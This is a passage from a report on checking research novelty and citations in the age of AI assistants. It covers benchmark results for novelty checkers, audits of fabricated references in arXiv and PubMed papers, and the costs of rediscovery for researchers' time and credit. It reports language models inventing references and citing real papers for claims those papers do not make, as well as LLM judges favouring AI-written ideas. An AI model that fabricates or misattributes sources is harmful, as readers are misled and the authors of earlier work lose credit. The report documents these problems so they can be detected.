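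### Catches and false alarms

Several existing checks caught nearly every disguise, but mostly because they rejected so much:

| Check | Disguises caught, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed, of 380 | False alarms on later-realized ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Si and colleagues' filter** | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| **AI Scientist** | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| **CoI-Agent** | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| **AI Scientist, version 2** | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
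| **ResearchAgent** | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| **AutoResearchClaw** | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| **ScholarEval** | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **ClaimNov** | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter rejected 359 proposals even when the original was absent, so its perfect catch rate means little. AutoResearchClaw compares only keywords and titles, and it caught almost nothing beyond the first level of disguise. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second AI Scientist had no pass mark or final verdict, so Liu and colleagues had to add one or the other. ScholarEval's zeros result from the pass mark they chose. With the best possible pass mark, it would have caught 359 disguises, with a false alarm rate of 29.5%.

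Each method can be scored by subtracting its false alarm rate from its catch rate. ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguises with 1.5% false alarms, for a score of 0.95. CoI-Agent scored 0.93, which was not a statistically reliable difference. A plain cutoff on embedding similarity scored 0.21, which is good evidence against relying on similarity alone.

The list of claims kept ClaimNov's false alarms low. When the same judge read the eight closest abstracts instead, it caught slightly more disguises, 373 of the 380, but its false alarm rate rose to 11.8%. A stricter rule that failed a proposal if any central claim was old caught all 380 but wrongly rejected 57% of the later-realized ideas. ClaimNov was more expensive than CoI-Agent in a small trial with pools of about 180 papers, costing about 9 cents per finished idea compared with about 5.

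The hybrids resemble causal scrubbing, which combined an old swap with a new tree. Rejecting such an idea would be wrong, but passing it without comment would leave the earlier work uncredited. ClaimNov passed 91 of the 100 hybrids, and CoI-Agent passed 76. But ClaimNov ranked the source of the added contribution first in only 25 cases, while a keyword search did so in 74. On the disputed claims, ClaimNov ranked the reviewer's paper first 21% of the time, and embedding search did so 37% of the time. These labels are rough, since annotators who checked 100 of the disputes considered only 59 genuine. Still, ClaimNov seems much better at deciding whether to reject an idea than at finding whom to credit. Liu and colleagues got better results by combining its verdict with the rankings from the simpler searches. With the keyword ranking, it both passed the hybrid and named the correct source in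 67 cases.

### When the source is harder to find

The 97% figure is limited mainly because Liu and colleagues put the original paper in the pool themselves, along with at most 19 others, so the test measures comparison more than search. For the 347 disguises with reported rankings, a keyword search also put the original first essentially every time, so even the heavier disguises kept enough of its vocabulary for the search to find it. An alignment proposal that renames a robotics method may keep much less of the original vocabulary.

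In practice a check has to find the paper and then recognize it. If the search finds the source 60% of the time, the catch rate falls to

$$0.60 \times 0.97 \approx 0.58$$

even with ClaimNov's excellent comparison. This fits Gupta and Pruthi's finding that software could detect disguised copying reliably only when they supplied the source.

When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200 papers, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40 proposals with the heaviest disguise, down from 35. CoI-Agent caught 35, but it also rejected eight proposals when the original was removed from the pool, compared with one for ClaimNov. These pools are still tiny compared with the 45 million papers that OpenScholar searches.

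*Novel or Not?* (2026) introduces a more realistic test for patents, in which the software must find the source itself. An AI agent searches large collections of patents and scientific papers published before the application's filing date, then writes an assessment that cites its evidence.

ClaimNov also did much worse on undisguised repeats of earlier work. Before choosing their later-realized ideas, Liu and colleagues had Claude generate 3,000 ideas. A separate AI labeler matched 837 of these to a paper that already contained the idea. On 407 of the matched ideas, ClaimNov rejected only 18%, while the judge that read abstracts rejected 55%.

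Some of those matches were wrong, so human annotators checked 15 of them and agreed that nine of the ideas had already been done. ClaimNov rejected one of the nine. The judge that read abstracts rejected seven of the nine, and also three of the six that the annotators considered new.

The annotators also checked 45 of the later-realized ideas, which were supposed to be new, and judged that 17 had already been done. ClaimNov had passed all 17. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, Liu and colleagues estimate that only 60% of the 400 later-realized ideas, or about 240, were new. ClaimNov rejected six of the 400, so counting only the new ideas would raise its false alarm rate from 1.5% to at most about 2.5%. But some of the other checks' apparent false alarms were probably correct rejections.

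These samples are small, with one annotator per idea, and experts often disagree about such cases, but the results are still a serious reason for caution. ClaimNov is very good at recognizing a deliberate copy of one paper, but it usually missed looser matches, which an agent is more likely to produce when it rediscovers something.

### How many rejections are correct

Even an accurate check can be wrong about many of the ideas it rejects if few ideas are old. If a share $\pi$ of ideas is old, the catch rate is $c$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, then the share of rejections that are correct is

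$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a check examines 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are old:

| Catch rate and false alarm rate | Old ideas rejected | New ideas rejected | Correct rejections | Old ideas passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **97% and 1.5%** (ClaimNov on disguises) | 97 | 13.5 | 88% | 3 |
| **97% and 11.8%** (about the same catch rate, without the list of claims) | 97 | 106 | 48% | 3 |
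| **58% and 1.5%** (search finds 60% of sources) | 58 | 13.5 | 81% | 42 |
| **18% and 1.5%** (ClaimNov on undisguised repeats) | 18 | 13.5 | 57% | 82 |

With a false alarm rate of 11.8%, slightly more than half of the ideas that fail the check are new. If only 3% of ideas were old, just two-thirds of ClaimNov's rejections would be correct, even with its best figures. Nobody knows what share of alignment ideas are old.

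A false alarm is also easier to correct than a missed old idea if the check names a paper, because the researcher can quickly find out whether the paper contains the idea by reading it. When the check misses an old idea, nothing prompts the researcher to look further, so they may work on it for months. A check that raises more false alarms may therefore still be useful to an individual researcher, but an automated system that discards every rejected idea needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

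### RINoBench

A model's explanation of its novelty rating may be more useful than the rating itself. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark built from 1,381 ideas in papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023. Schopf and Färber chose papers whose reviewers largely agreed on novelty and used a language model to condense each paper's reviewer comments into a single explanation. Each tested model received the idea and, on average, 25 abstracts of work the paper had cited. It had to rate the idea from 1 ("not novel") to 5 (highly innovative) and explain its rating.

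The models' reasoning resembled the experts'. GPT-5 covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and it invented very little. But its novelty ratings were poor. Schopf and Färber used the F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it gives a rating with how many of the ideas that deserve that rating it finds. Averaged over the five ratings, GPT-5 had the best F1 of the seven models, 17.2 out of 100, but picking ratings at random would score about 18.5 on the same test set. GPT-5's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average, while answering "3" every time would have been off by 0.86.

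The models mostly gave ratings of 3 or 4. None identified any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers had found not novel at all. They could list what an idea shared with earlier work but did not conclude that too little of it was new. A researcher might do better to read the model's list of overlaps and ignore its rating.

However, RINoBench provides little evidence about whether models can detect uncited prior art. The models saw only work that each idea's authors had cited, and Schopf and Färber removed ideas whose reviewers had relied on other papers. This excludes the cases closest to unacknowledged repackaging, in which a reviewer points to a source the author left out. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

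### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Newer models are not reliably better judges. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of ideas and asked which was more novel. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated ICLR 2026 paper whose reviewers had praised its originality. The other came from a poorly rated paper or was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a single attempt. One version of the prompt included a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. On pairs with an AI-written idea, deleting that sentence changed GPT-5.4's result in 56% of cases and lowered its accuracy by 53 percentage points, to below 50%.

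More elaborate checks did no better. Giving the models five related abstracts helped some and made little difference to others. A newer model with unlimited web search scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. The Idea Novelty Checker and the second AI Scientist both scored below the cheapest simple prompt, by 8 to 29 points.

These results are stronger evidence against novelty ratings than against searching for a particular precedent. Sternlicht and colleagues asked whether an idea was original enough for a leading conference, and by that standard a routine combination of known methods fails even if nobody has published it. A search cannot settle that question, and it can mislead the judge. In one case, the search returned two papers that each contained half of an idea, and the judge dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients",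 although reviewers had considered it original.

Language models also seem to favor ideas that models wrote. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), models rated AI-written research questions as highly novel and preferred them to questions from real papers, while experts in the field preferred the human ones. This is a problem for any system that uses similar models to propose and judge ideas. Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write their disguises, generate ideas and give ClaimNov's verdicts. They repeated the final step with two models from other companies, which caught fewer disguises. The list of claims still reduced false alarms, from 25 to 1 of the 400 later-realized ideas with one model and from 104 to 26 with the other.

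### Alignment papers and forum posts

No one seems to have published a catch rate or false alarm rate for any novelty check on alignment research or forum posts. The conference papers in these studies may include some on AI safety, but the catch rate for ideas borrowed from economics or control theory could be much lower than the rate for machine learning as a whole.

Forum posts would also need a suitable reference pool. A check could use the version of Scry announced in *Show LW*, which searches LessWrong and arXiv together. Comparing the claims may be harder. ClaimNov extracts them from abstracts, which many posts lack. When Liu and colleagues used papers' introductions instead, the F1 score for matching claims found by human annotators fell from 0.58 to 0.49. ClaimNov's claim types also suit papers with methods and measurements. It is unclear how well they would fit a forum argument,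 such as the objection that a robot stops asking for permission once it is certain what people want.

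## Fabricated and unsupported citations

A novelty check looks for earlier work before a paper appears. After that, readers depend on the paper's references, and an AI assistant may have written those too. A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. An *unsupported citation* refers to a real work that does not say what the author cites it for. A reference list can also lack the one work it most needs. The invented paper on dissent-gated oversight could have all three faults:

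| Fault | In the 2026 paper | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated citation** | Credits the halting rule to a 2017 article that nobody wrote | Nothing |
| **Unsupported citation** | Cites a real survey of robot safety as evidence that nobody has tried the rule, which the survey never discusses | A real paper about something else |
| **Missing citation** | Never mentions the 2015 paper on committee stopping | No sign that there is anything to look for |

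Only the missing citation directly conceals the rediscovery. If the researcher corrected the other two, the paper would still present committee stopping as new. If it properly credited the 2015 work, readers could tell that its main idea was not new, even if ten of its other references were fake.

The other two faults make older work harder to find. People and AI assistants both find precedents by following references backward, and they cannot follow a fabricated one. Garfield found duplicates by looking for papers with references in common, but a reference that a model has made up will not match anything the 2015 paper cites. A false reference can also take the place of the right one. A reviewer who sees a citation beside the halting rule may assume that the researcher has already dealt with prior art.

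### Why models invent references

A language model writing without retrieval predicts a reference token by token, like any other text. It usually gets a famous paper's title right because the title appears so often in the training data. For an obscure paper, the model may have learned only which words, authors and journals tend to go with the topic. It can still produce a correctly formatted reference, but nothing in the process checks whether the paper exists.

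If a model gets each of the five parts of a reference (authors, title, venue, year and identifier) right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole reference is right only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. According to *MuninAI* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch tested the accuracy of each part across 931 papers and found that models did worst on the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article. Much of a DOI is arbitrary, so a model can't work it out from the paper's subject.

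Fabricated citations often mix real and invented parts. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls these "chimeric" references and found nine in 50 recent surveys of research on language models. One survey cited Scideator, a real tool for generating research ideas, but listed its authors as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and named a journal that had not published it. A language model that generates a citation one plausible piece at a time would produce this mixture, but İlter points out that a person working from memory, or faulty reference software, could make some of the same errors.

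The rate of fabricated citations depends heavily on the system. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* describes a small test on questions about a childhood operation. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 citations and ChatGPT-4o 5 of its 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned guidelines too vaguely to look up. All 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that searches the literature, were real.

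### An audit of 111 million references

Tests like this measure the fabricated citations that models produce. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues measured how many remain in papers, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove items that were not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second attempt at extracting the titles reduced this to 1.54%, and they searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

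Some real references fail every search because of a typing error or because no database lists the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not count every unmatched reference as fabricated. They estimated how far the unmatched share had risen since before ChatGPT. In simplified form, the estimate for month $t$ is

$$H_t = N_t\,(u_t - u_0)$$

where $N_t$ is the number of references, $u_t$ the share without a match, and $u_0$ the share without a match before language models came into wide use. If $u_0$ is 1.0% and $u_t$ is 1.4%, a million references contain about 4,000 fabricated ones, but the method can't identify them.

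| Collection | Papers checked | Fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **arXiv** | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| **bioRxiv** (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| **SSRN** (social science, law and humanities preprints) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| **PubMed Central** (biomedical journal articles) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025, assuming that the trend continued to December. The figure is not a count from the 111 million references. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample and evidently scaled up the result.

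They consider the estimate conservative because they looked only for titles that do not exist. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so they could easily miss a fabricated title that several papers had copied. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists.

Most of the affected papers had only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Within arXiv, they were higher in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44).

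Solo authors and small teams had higher rates of fabricated citations than large teams. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained fabricated citations had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers. That gap had largely closed by 2025 because the first group's output had grown faster. Newcomers are also the least likely to know the older literature, so they benefit most from reliable citations and are probably the least able to notice false ones.

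Moderators and journals caught few of these references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, about 4.5 times the share in accepted papers. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The team also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after journal review.

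Fabricated references also disproportionately name well-known researchers. Their author names were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. When they did match one, that researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers in comparable real references. The share with male names was 6.4 percentage points higher, which Zhao and colleagues treat as suggestive. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes Sarah S. Richardson, who was named in a fabricated reference and found out only because a journal editor wrote to her.

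The real references in these papers also went disproportionately to prominent authors. This seems to conflict with Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that researchers who adopted AI cited work with slightly fewer citations, and the two studies share four authors. But Kusumegi and colleagues studied everyone who seemed to have started writing with AI, whereas papers with fabricated references probably come from the people who checked least. If careless use of an assistant shifts citations toward prominent authors, a forgotten robotics paper is less likely to be cited.

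### Biomedical papers in *The Lancet*

The same month, Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a stricter audit in *The Lancet*. According to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, they took 125.6 million references from 2.47 million articles in PubMed Central and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identification number. Software compared each reference with the record for its number. The researchers classified a reference as fabricated if it didn't match the record and no database contained the cited title. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

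CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the rates in two units that are easy to confuse:

| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers with at least one fabricated reference** | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| **Fabricated references per 10,000 papers** | About 4 | 51.3 (end of year) | 56.9 |

One in 277 papers is about 36 per 10,000. The second figure is higher because some papers had several fabricated references. In one article on a urological operation, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

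The average article had about 39 references with a PubMed number, so 56.9 per 10,000 papers is about 0.014% of references. That is roughly a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same collection in August 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from the methods. Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed number, which may have removed many of the fakes, because an invented article has no number of its own. They estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but, as Practical Neurology notes, they did not estimate how many they had missed. Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount, because anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would raise their estimate. The true rate may lie between the two.

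Both audits show a steep rise in fabricated references from mid-2024. Neither establishes that a language model wrote any particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues also suspect paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

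### How to check a reference

İlter's study shows how citation checking can go wrong. In January, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in the 50 surveys could not be traced. After a question from a reader, İlter rechecked the citations and in November corrected the rate to 0.14%.

The first step is to split each reference into its parts. İlter's original software read the surveys as PDF files, where missing spaces had joined some DOIs to the words after them, so valid identifiers looked invented. It also counted pieces of tables as references and found no references in 16 surveys. The corrected version used the surveys' source files and recovered 9,281 references.

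Next, the software looks up any identifier, then searches databases for the title. Titles in databases often differ slightly from those in reference lists, so it has to accept approximate matches. A common measure is

$$s(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns title $a$ into title $b$, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are their lengths. İlter accepted matches of at least 85%. But "Committee stopping for robots" and "Committee voting for robots" are only four changes apart, which gives $1 - 4/29$, or 86%, although the methods are different. İlter therefore also required every important word to have a close counterpart in the other title, and "stopping" has none.

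The third step is triage. İlter's software verified 8,645 references and sorted the others into categories, keeping "not found" separate from "not checked" so that a database failure would not count against an author. The categories that seemed most suspicious held 49 references, which included only five of the 13 that İlter judged fabricated. The other eight resembled real works closely enough to pass as partial matches. Two chimeric references had the correct identifier but a false title and false authors, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them.

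In the last step, İlter reviewed 326 references by hand with help from Claude. İlter found 189 as cited or under a later title, and another 79 were blog posts, technical reports and similar items that the software had not recognized. No second person independently checked the verdicts. Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two surveys. This is a more concentrated pattern than Zhao and colleagues found, but 50 surveys are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

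None of the 939 citations that İlter had originally called phantoms turned out to be fabricated. At a larger scale, even a very accurate checker produces many false flags. A checker that wrongly flags 0.1% of real references would produce about 111,000 false flags in 111 million references. In the *Lancet* audit, the same error rate would have produced about 97,000, or 24 times the number of fabrications reported. Topaz and colleagues needed several rounds of filtering to reduce the false flags to roughly 360, about four per million references.

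Publicly available tools are nowhere near that. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were fabricated or had other serious errors:

| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| **RefChecker** | 32 | 36 |
| **CheckIfExist** | 31 | 34 |
| **Hallucinator** | 29 | 28 |
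| **HalRef** | 24 | 53 |
| **HalluCiteChecker** | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. An author with 40 references and an hour to spare can tolerate that many false flags, but for a conference with hundreds of thousands of references, nearly all of them good, almost every flag would be false. The test was small and drew its references from only three documents, but it supports Badalova and Mayr's advice to treat a flag only as a reason to check the reference.

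### Machine learning conferences and arXiv

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them (1.1%), although three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at the computational linguistics conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025, the most recent. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

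The NeurIPS organizers responded that such errors do not necessarily invalidate a paper. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes this statement and attacks it. The organizers are right that an experiment can be sound even if the reference list is not. But references are part of the evidence for judging whether an idea is new, and a reader who can't identify a cited paper can't compare the idea with it, however the error arose.

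Nobody seems to have published figures for AI safety or alignment papers, though some of the papers in these counts may be about safety. The mini-papers from the August study of automated alignment researchers would be an obvious place to start. Each of the 1,601 methods needed at least five citations, so there should be more than 8,000 references. At İlter's rate, about 11 would be fabricated. One mini-paper already has a similar error, the reference with a correct identification number but the wrong title and year. Forum posts would need a different check, because their authors mostly cite by linking. A reader can catch an invented link with one click, but a working link may still not support the claim.

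ArXiv has the clearest penalty, a one-year ban, announced in May, for authors who submit unchecked AI output. FlowingData (2026) quotes the rule that every named author is responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that do not exist and leftover instructions from the model. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). ArXiv also now limits each author to two new submissions a month. Gault (2026) reported in October that submissions had doubled in two years.

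NeurIPS 2026 made authors fully responsible for their references and told them to verify citations, but it did not require them to disclose routine help from language models, such as grammar editing. ICLR 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model.

It is less clear whether a fabricated citation is misconduct. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that such a citation can't be plagiarism, because it takes nothing from anybody. It could count as fabrication where citations serve as a paper's data, as in a review that draws its conclusions from the studies it lists.

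These rules mostly target references that do not exist. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports that one Chinese journal, *Science Technology and Engineering*, goes further. Its October rules also classify as serious misconduct citing a real work for something it does not say, padding a list with unread works, and presenting a second-hand citation as first-hand. Authors can be banned for three to five years, or permanently. Even these rules do not mention leaving out the work that contains the idea.

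### Real references to unread papers

Fabricated citations may be a temporary problem. They are among the easiest errors for software to catch, because it only has to check whether the cited work exists, and assistants that retrieve documents can avoid most of them. The audits show no decline so far, but they lag behind the technology. Zhao and colleagues' figures stop in August 2025. Biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those published in early 2026 mostly reflect the assistants of mid-2025. The continued rise is good evidence that authors were not checking their citations, but weak evidence about current models.

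Unsupported citations are harder to get rid of than fabricated ones. Zhao and colleagues consider them more common and say that detecting them reliably is still an open problem. Mohammad Hosseini, who warned that users may not know when a tool has plagiarized, calls inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations the "bigger and more important problem" in infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis* (2026). To find unsupported citations, a checker has to read the source and compare it with the claim, and *From existence checking to semantic auditing* argues that verification should move toward this. People made citation errors long before AI. Topaz and colleagues cite reviews in which about a quarter of references in medical journals contained some kind of error.

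A reference can also be correct and still hide how the author used it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* describes authors who take their description of a paper from a later one but cite only the original. The study combines similar wording and shared references to look for this practice in 20,801 papers that cite earlier work on a type of cancer drug. An AI assistant makes this practice easier because it can summarize a paper the author never opens and supply an accurate reference to it.

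For detecting rediscovery, citations to papers the researcher hasn't read are a bigger problem than fabricated ones. A reader who finds a made-up reference at least learns that nobody checked the list. But an assistant could correctly cite the 2015 paper for the sentence "Researchers have long studied how robots can ask for help", and the researcher would still have to open the paper to learn that it contains the method.

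## Effects on research time and credit

A researcher who starts work on dissent-gated oversight and finds the 2015 paper on committee stopping three months later has lost most of that time. Reading the paper first would have let them change plans before starting. But searching also takes time, and most of the papers a search finds will be about something else.

### When a search pays for itself

Earlier work is *decisive* if finding it would make a researcher drop the project as planned. Let $p$ be the chance that a search finds such work, $W$ the work this would save, $S$ the time the search takes, $m$ the number of false matches, and $k$ the time needed to rule out each one. Searching saves time on average if

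$$p\,W > S + m\,k$$

The table applies this to a person's three-month project and an automated alignment researcher's thirty-minute training run. The numbers are illustrative. In both columns, one idea in twelve has decisive prior art and the search finds it 60% of the time, so $p$ is 5%.

| | Three-month project | Thirty-minute experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Work saved by a decisive match** | 400 hours | 30 minutes |
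| **Time to search** | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| **Time to rule out false matches** | 3 hours (six at 30 minutes) | 4 minutes (two at 2 minutes) |
| **Average saving at $p$ = 5%** | 20 hours | 1.5 minutes |
| **Search pays if $p$ is above** | 1.75% | 30% |

A seven-hour search saves the person 20 hours on average. The agent searches much faster than the person, but its search still takes six times as long as the time it saves. If the only goal is to save time, the agent should usually run the experiment without searching first.

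For the person, the time saved by searching is closer to the time spent than the table suggests. In the 1966 survey that Clancy reviews, the risk that someone had anticipated a project was about 2.5%. At that rate, a search with the same 60% chance of finding the earlier work would save six hours on average, slightly less than it takes. But the formula leaves out other benefits of reading, such as finding a better baseline or learning why an earlier attempt failed.

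Agents can also share the work of a search. In the August study, each team tried about 150 methods per problem, which took 75 hours of training at half an hour each, and the librarians' survey served all of them. But a single match will rarely make all 150 runs unnecessary, because the agents are testing how well a method works on their own model, and the earlier paper probably tested a different one.

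People's time is likely to be the largest expense. The April study cost about $22 per agent-hour, so a half-hour experiment cost about $11. If someone who earns $60 an hour spends 15 minutes reading a possible match, that costs $15.

### What a duplicate costs other people

The formula includes only the searcher's time. If an agent's result repeats earlier work and 200 readers each spend 15 minutes working out how it relates to what they already know, they lose 50 hours in total. At a 5% chance of duplication, the average loss is 2.5 hours, far more than the nine minutes the agent would spend searching. So the search is worthwhile for the field even though it takes the agent more time than it saves the agent.

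Few experiments lead to a publication, so it makes sense to run the quick ones first and search for precedents to the best results before publishing them. By then, researchers can also describe the mechanism precisely. Unfortunately, they also have the least personal reason to search at that point, because finding an earlier paper can no longer save them work and may make them lose a claim to novelty.

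Readers lose time for as long as an idea has several names. Someone who wants all the evidence on swapping activity between two runs of a network has to search for "interchange interventions", "activation patching" and "resampling ablations", then decide which differences between them matter. Jenner and colleagues had to write a long comparison to do this for causal scrubbing and related methods.

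A duplicate can still have some value as a second test of an old method, especially if replication is as scarce as it looks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers that cite one runs from 0 to 27.8%. This is weak evidence about how often replication happens, because one person coded the papers and new papers usually appear before anyone has replicated them.

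If the duplicate project is worth 100 hours of work as a replication, finding the earlier paper saves 300 hours instead of 400. The average saving falls from 20 hours to 15, which is still longer than the search takes. A researcher who finds the paper can also choose to replicate it, using the same measurements so the results are easy to compare. An accidental duplicate can't serve as confirmation until somebody notices that both papers test the same idea.

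### Priority and the Matthew effect

Under the rule of *priority*, scientists credit a discovery to whoever published it first. In practice, much of the credit goes to people readers already know. When a famous scientist and an unknown one independently make the same discovery, the famous one tends to get most of it. Merton named this the *Matthew effect* in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more.

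A new name can make this worse, because people who adopt it usually cite the paper where they first saw it. This seems to have happened with activation patching.

Researchers also lose credit as later work builds on theirs. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians cite the results a proof directly relies on, but not normally the results behind those. If AI systems produce a growing share of the intermediate proofs, the people who proved the earlier results will disappear from reference lists even when every AI-generated proof cites its direct sources correctly.

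Academics outside the alignment community lose credit when alignment researchers do not read their papers. Belinkov made this complaint about work on models' internal representations. Forum authors can lose credit when a conference author, or an assistant such as OpenScholar, searches only academic papers. A missing citation can matter a great deal to a junior researcher, who may have only one or two ideas to show an employer. Well-known researchers, by contrast, receive credit in fabricated references for papers they never wrote.

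AI may also take over some of the work that earns junior researchers credit. One researcher told Peter Hall of Scientific American that the work AI can now automate is the kind she would normally give to graduate students. Junior researchers are also likely to face accusations, because they have had less time to learn the older literature. No one seems to have counted how often any of these groups loses credit in alignment.

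A missing citation doesn't always deprive someone of credit. Brian Martin, who has written about types of plagiarism, notes that a biologist need not cite Darwin when discussing evolution because everyone knows whose idea it was. By that standard, an alignment paper can mention neural networks without naming their inventors, but it should cite the source of a specific idea such as committee stopping.

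### A commentary on plagiarism of ideas

In May 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a commentary by David Resnik (a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health), Mohammad Hosseini and colleagues. Northwestern University reports that the commentary weighs several ways to define plagiarism when researchers write with generative AI. Most policies cover both copied text and copied ideas. Copied text is becoming less of a concern because AI tools rephrase so easily, but copied ideas are still a concern.

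The commentary recommends revising definitions of research misconduct to say that a person can commit it while using generative AI. Hosseini hopes this will make clear that users are responsible for avoiding plagiarism. Penalties for misconduct can include retraction, loss of funding, dismissal and withdrawal of a degree.

This change would stop researchers from blaming the tool, but it would not make copied ideas easier to find. If the rules still required intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, publishing an AI system's suggestion without any background reading might count as reckless. Publishing it after a careful search that missed an older paper because the paper used different terms probably would not, and the older paper's authors would still go without credit.

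*Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, an essay by the lawyers Mark Lemley and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, distinguishes copyright infringement, dishonesty about where material came from, and poor scholarship, such as not knowing the relevant literature. An honest rediscovery after too little reading is poor scholarship, and its author should correct the paper but has not deceived anyone.

Questions about rediscovery and credit also arise in writing about plagiarism. Stephen Downes, who comments on education and technology, read a post on AI and plagiarism whose author claimed to make a basic point that nobody else had made. Downes asked why the post was not a copy of Resnik and Hosseini's idea, or of Lemley and Ouellette's.

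### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute in mathematics in September 2026 raised the harder question of how to trace an idea that its first authors have not yet published. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the velocity $u$ of a fluid:

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla P + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ an outside force. The Euler equations are the same without viscosity. A famous problem was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official statement has four versions. In A and B, flows with no outside force stay smooth, while in C and D, a flow can blow up under a smooth force.

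Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on blowup in what Buckmaster describes as a personal collaboration. They were extending an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blowup with rough forces. On August 15, with extensive help from AI models, Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had not yet published the result when OpenAI started its own effort on September 1.

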